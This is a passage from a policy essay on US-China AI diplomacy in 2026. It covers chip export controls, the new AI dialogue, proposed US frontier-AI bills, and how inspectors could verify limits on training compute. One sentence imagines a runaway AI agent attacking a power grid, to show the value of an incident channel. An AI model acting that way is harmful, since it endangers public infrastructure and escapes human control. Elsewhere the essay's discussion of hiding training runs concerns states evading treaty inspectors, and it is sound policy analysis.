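The terms would also be hard to settle. Suppose the United States has ten million advanced chips and China has two million. If they freeze their stocks, the United States keeps its fivefold advantage, and China has the same objection that Tirpitz had to a fixed ratio of ships. If they cap the size of each training run, both can build equally large models, but the United States can train five times as many or run five times as many copies.

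### Cutting off the supply of chips

The closest modern parallel to Britain's power over trade is American power over chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and American export rules largely determine which of them Chinese companies may buy. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access, including to data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a grade below the company's best.

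German officials had to guess what Britain would do to their imports in a future war. The United States has already restricted China's supply in peacetime for several years, so an American promise of moderation would have to convince Chinese officials despite that experience.

How much China would suffer from a cutoff depends on how it gets its computing power. Chips already in a Shanghai data centre would keep working after relations broke down, but American companies could cut off rented computing power and access to their models. China could therefore rely somewhat on chips it had already received, but it would be foolish to rely on rented ones just because a treaty promised access, since Washington could withdraw from it.

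China is trying to make its own chips instead of relying on American ones. Bessent said it had placed few orders for the H200, and he thought its chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Germany's economic planners reached a similar conclusion about self-sufficiency in 1912, but their finance ministry would not pay for the grain. China's programme suggests that an American promise about human control of weapons would not address one of Beijing's main worries. It does not prove that China distrusts every American promise, because China would want a chip industry for commercial reasons anyway.

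### What the two governments say about each other

Chinese leaders have said publicly that they fear being shut out of AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same month, the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*.

The United States and China began talking about AI again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the United States could discuss AI safety with China because "we are in the lead". This may have helped win American support for the talks, but a Chinese official could infer that Washington would lose interest if the lead disappeared. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that in July former American officials defended the talks as a way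 to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would give a Chinese delegate who read the report a reason to say less.

China and the United States held their first formal session on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. This agreement between the texts is an improvement on November, when only one side described a military agreement. But Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve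 American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The dialogue covers ways of testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements had still not explained by mid-November who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still be useful, as the commission of inquiry was after the North Sea shooting of 1904. An alert that a runaway AI agent, not an army, had attacked a power grid might help prevent a war even if neither government trusted the other's plans.

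In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Senator Maria Cantwell and sixteen colleagues have asked for a formal agreement that would cover the development of frontier models as well as their use, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

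None of these statements is strong evidence of what either government privately believes. American conduct is better evidence. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the government tightened the chip rules in the same week as the summit. It was clearly not planning to rely on Chinese restraint. There is less evidence about Beijing, which mostly calls for cooperation in its public texts and rarely discusses whether American promises are credible.

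### Would an American law impress Beijing?

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two kinds of cost, both proposed by other scholars, to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Instalment costs are those a state commits itself to keep bearing, such as the expense and intrusion of hosting foreign inspectors every year. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the state can recover them later if it behaves as promised. Spending to make AI models easier to understand might be an example, since it could eventually produce better products.

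A domestic law could bind a government, because a president would need Congress to repeal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows where they differ.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the models | Limits on pace |
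|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator may impose them |

A Chinese reader would have most reason to notice the last row. The SAFE draft would let a federal centre require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing frontier models. A government determined to dominate China would be reluctant to accept such a limit on capability. The other two bills mainly control which models reach the public, so a developer could still build a more powerful model without releasing it.

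Even the SAFE draft would leave foreigners with doubts. It would allow the centre to set limits but not require it to, so a new president could appoint officials who never used the power. Because the proposals are aimed at companies, a Chinese planner would also want to know whether the American armed forces could continue using a model that the Commerce Secretary had kept off the market.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also have to win over Americans, which further weakens the signal to rivals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the original Act's Republican sponsor, who promised it would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". Palmerston had made a similar case to Parliament for the Declaration of Paris, from which Brongniart in Poitiers drew the obvious conclusion.

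Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main limits could not apply before July 2028. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the three, and the SAFE draft had one Republican backer. Foreign governments could judge from this how hard American politicians will try to bind their own companies, just as they could judge British politicians by Britain's failure to ratify in 1911. For now they will see more action from the executive branch than from Congress. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but it could withdraw that order as quickly as it gave it.

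Chinese law would also give an American official little evidence of restraint in military or frontier AI. China already makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator before launch, but the rules mostly concern political content, and the ruling party can change them without facing an opposition.

### What inspectors could find out

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so a treaty could set a limit on that number. Inspectors could estimate it from three quantities:

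operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of running time

If the limit for one model is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and a hidden site with 10,000 would take about 290. Counting the chips therefore shows the shortest time in which a state could break the limit, but not what the chips have been used for.

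Electricity use is a useful second check. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the large site draws 140 megawatts and the hidden one draws 14. The large site is as conspicuous as a large factory, while the hidden one could pass for an ordinary data centre that hosts websites.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most computing a declared site could do | What the chips do, and chips held elsewhere |
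| Power use | Whether the chips are busy | Whether they are training a model or answering users |
| Records kept on the chips | What the chips computed, and when | Older chips without the feature, and records that someone has altered |
| Site visits | Serial numbers, cabling and tampering | Sites nobody has declared |

Records on the chips would be the most informative. In one version, a chip regularly saves a fingerprint of the model during training. The developer later gives inspectors the model and data for a short stretch of the run, and they repeat that stretch and compare fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ, the developer has lied about the run. But the developer could forge the record unless the chips are secure, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away.

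Verification chips would also raise a problem of trust, because a chip that can report on its owner might also let a foreign government switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If the United States supplied the verification hardware, China might see it as another way to cut off its computing power, so both sides would need to be able to examine the design.

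Inspections, cameras and power meters need much less new technology, though governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most secret buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, and finds that following chips from the factory looks more effective than searching for secret data centres. Having few factories to monitor makes this easier. Recent experience is less encouraging. Hashim and colleagues report that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had really "counted every one". A registry would have to be more reliable than that and account for the many chips already in use.

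*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to search for hidden sites. Satellites could look for their heat, and inspectors could compare a data centre with its building plans to find undeclared rooms. A state could evade both by spreading its training over many small sites. Whistleblowers would then be more useful than satellites, because a very scattered network would need many accomplices.

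The chance of catching a cheater also depends on how long the training run takes. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering the hidden site with 10,000 chips, they have about a 63% chance of finding it during the 290 days it needs. With 50,000 chips, the site would finish in 58 days, and if it were no easier to find, they would have only an 18% chance. Better training methods would help a cheater in the same way. If the computing needed to train a given model halved each year, then after two years a run at the legal limit could produce a model that today takes four times that limit.

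A treaty could require owners to power down any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes this requirement, along with continuous inspection of how declared sites use their chips. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is off, but shutting it down would also stop its ordinary uses, such as medical research or running a bank's software.

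These methods are imperfect, but inspectors could use them to check a limit on training runs every month in peacetime, which nobody could do for the Declaration of London. Inspectors have no comparable way to check the Shenzhen promise, which, like the Declaration, would face its real test in a war.

### Whether the leader should move first

Bessent's emphasis on keeping the lead rests on a calculation. If the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for two while China carries on, it loses a quarter of its lead. It also cannot be sure that China will use the time to make its own models safer. The naval record partly supports this argument, since Germany built more battleships while Britain was building fewer.

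The psychologist Charles Osgood argued the opposite in 1962. He proposed that one side in an arms race announce a small concession, carry it out whatever the other side said, and invite a similar step in return. The first side would go further if its rival responded, and would have lost little if it didn't. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests.

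A different case supports the sceptics. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspection system, and laboratories are easy to hide. Under the 1963 test ban, by contrast, each side could detect cheating from outside the other's territory, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to conceal.

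A pause in AI training would be harder for a rival to verify than a pause in nuclear tests, because training, like laboratory work, is difficult to observe from outside. A government that wanted to try Osgood's method with AI would do better to begin with something its rival could see. It might stop construction of one large data centre for three months, which satellites could confirm, or invite foreign inspectors to count the chips at another. If the United States paused construction and China did not respond, the United States would have lost three months of construction at a single site.

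Such steps could reassure China about the pace of American progress, but they would not restore its access to chips. Washington could ease China's fears about access by selling it more chips, but that would help build the Chinese models that Bessent calls dangerous. A compromise might be to sell chips only to sites that accepted inspection. China would then have to believe that the inspectors were counting chips, not choosing targets for the next round of export controls.
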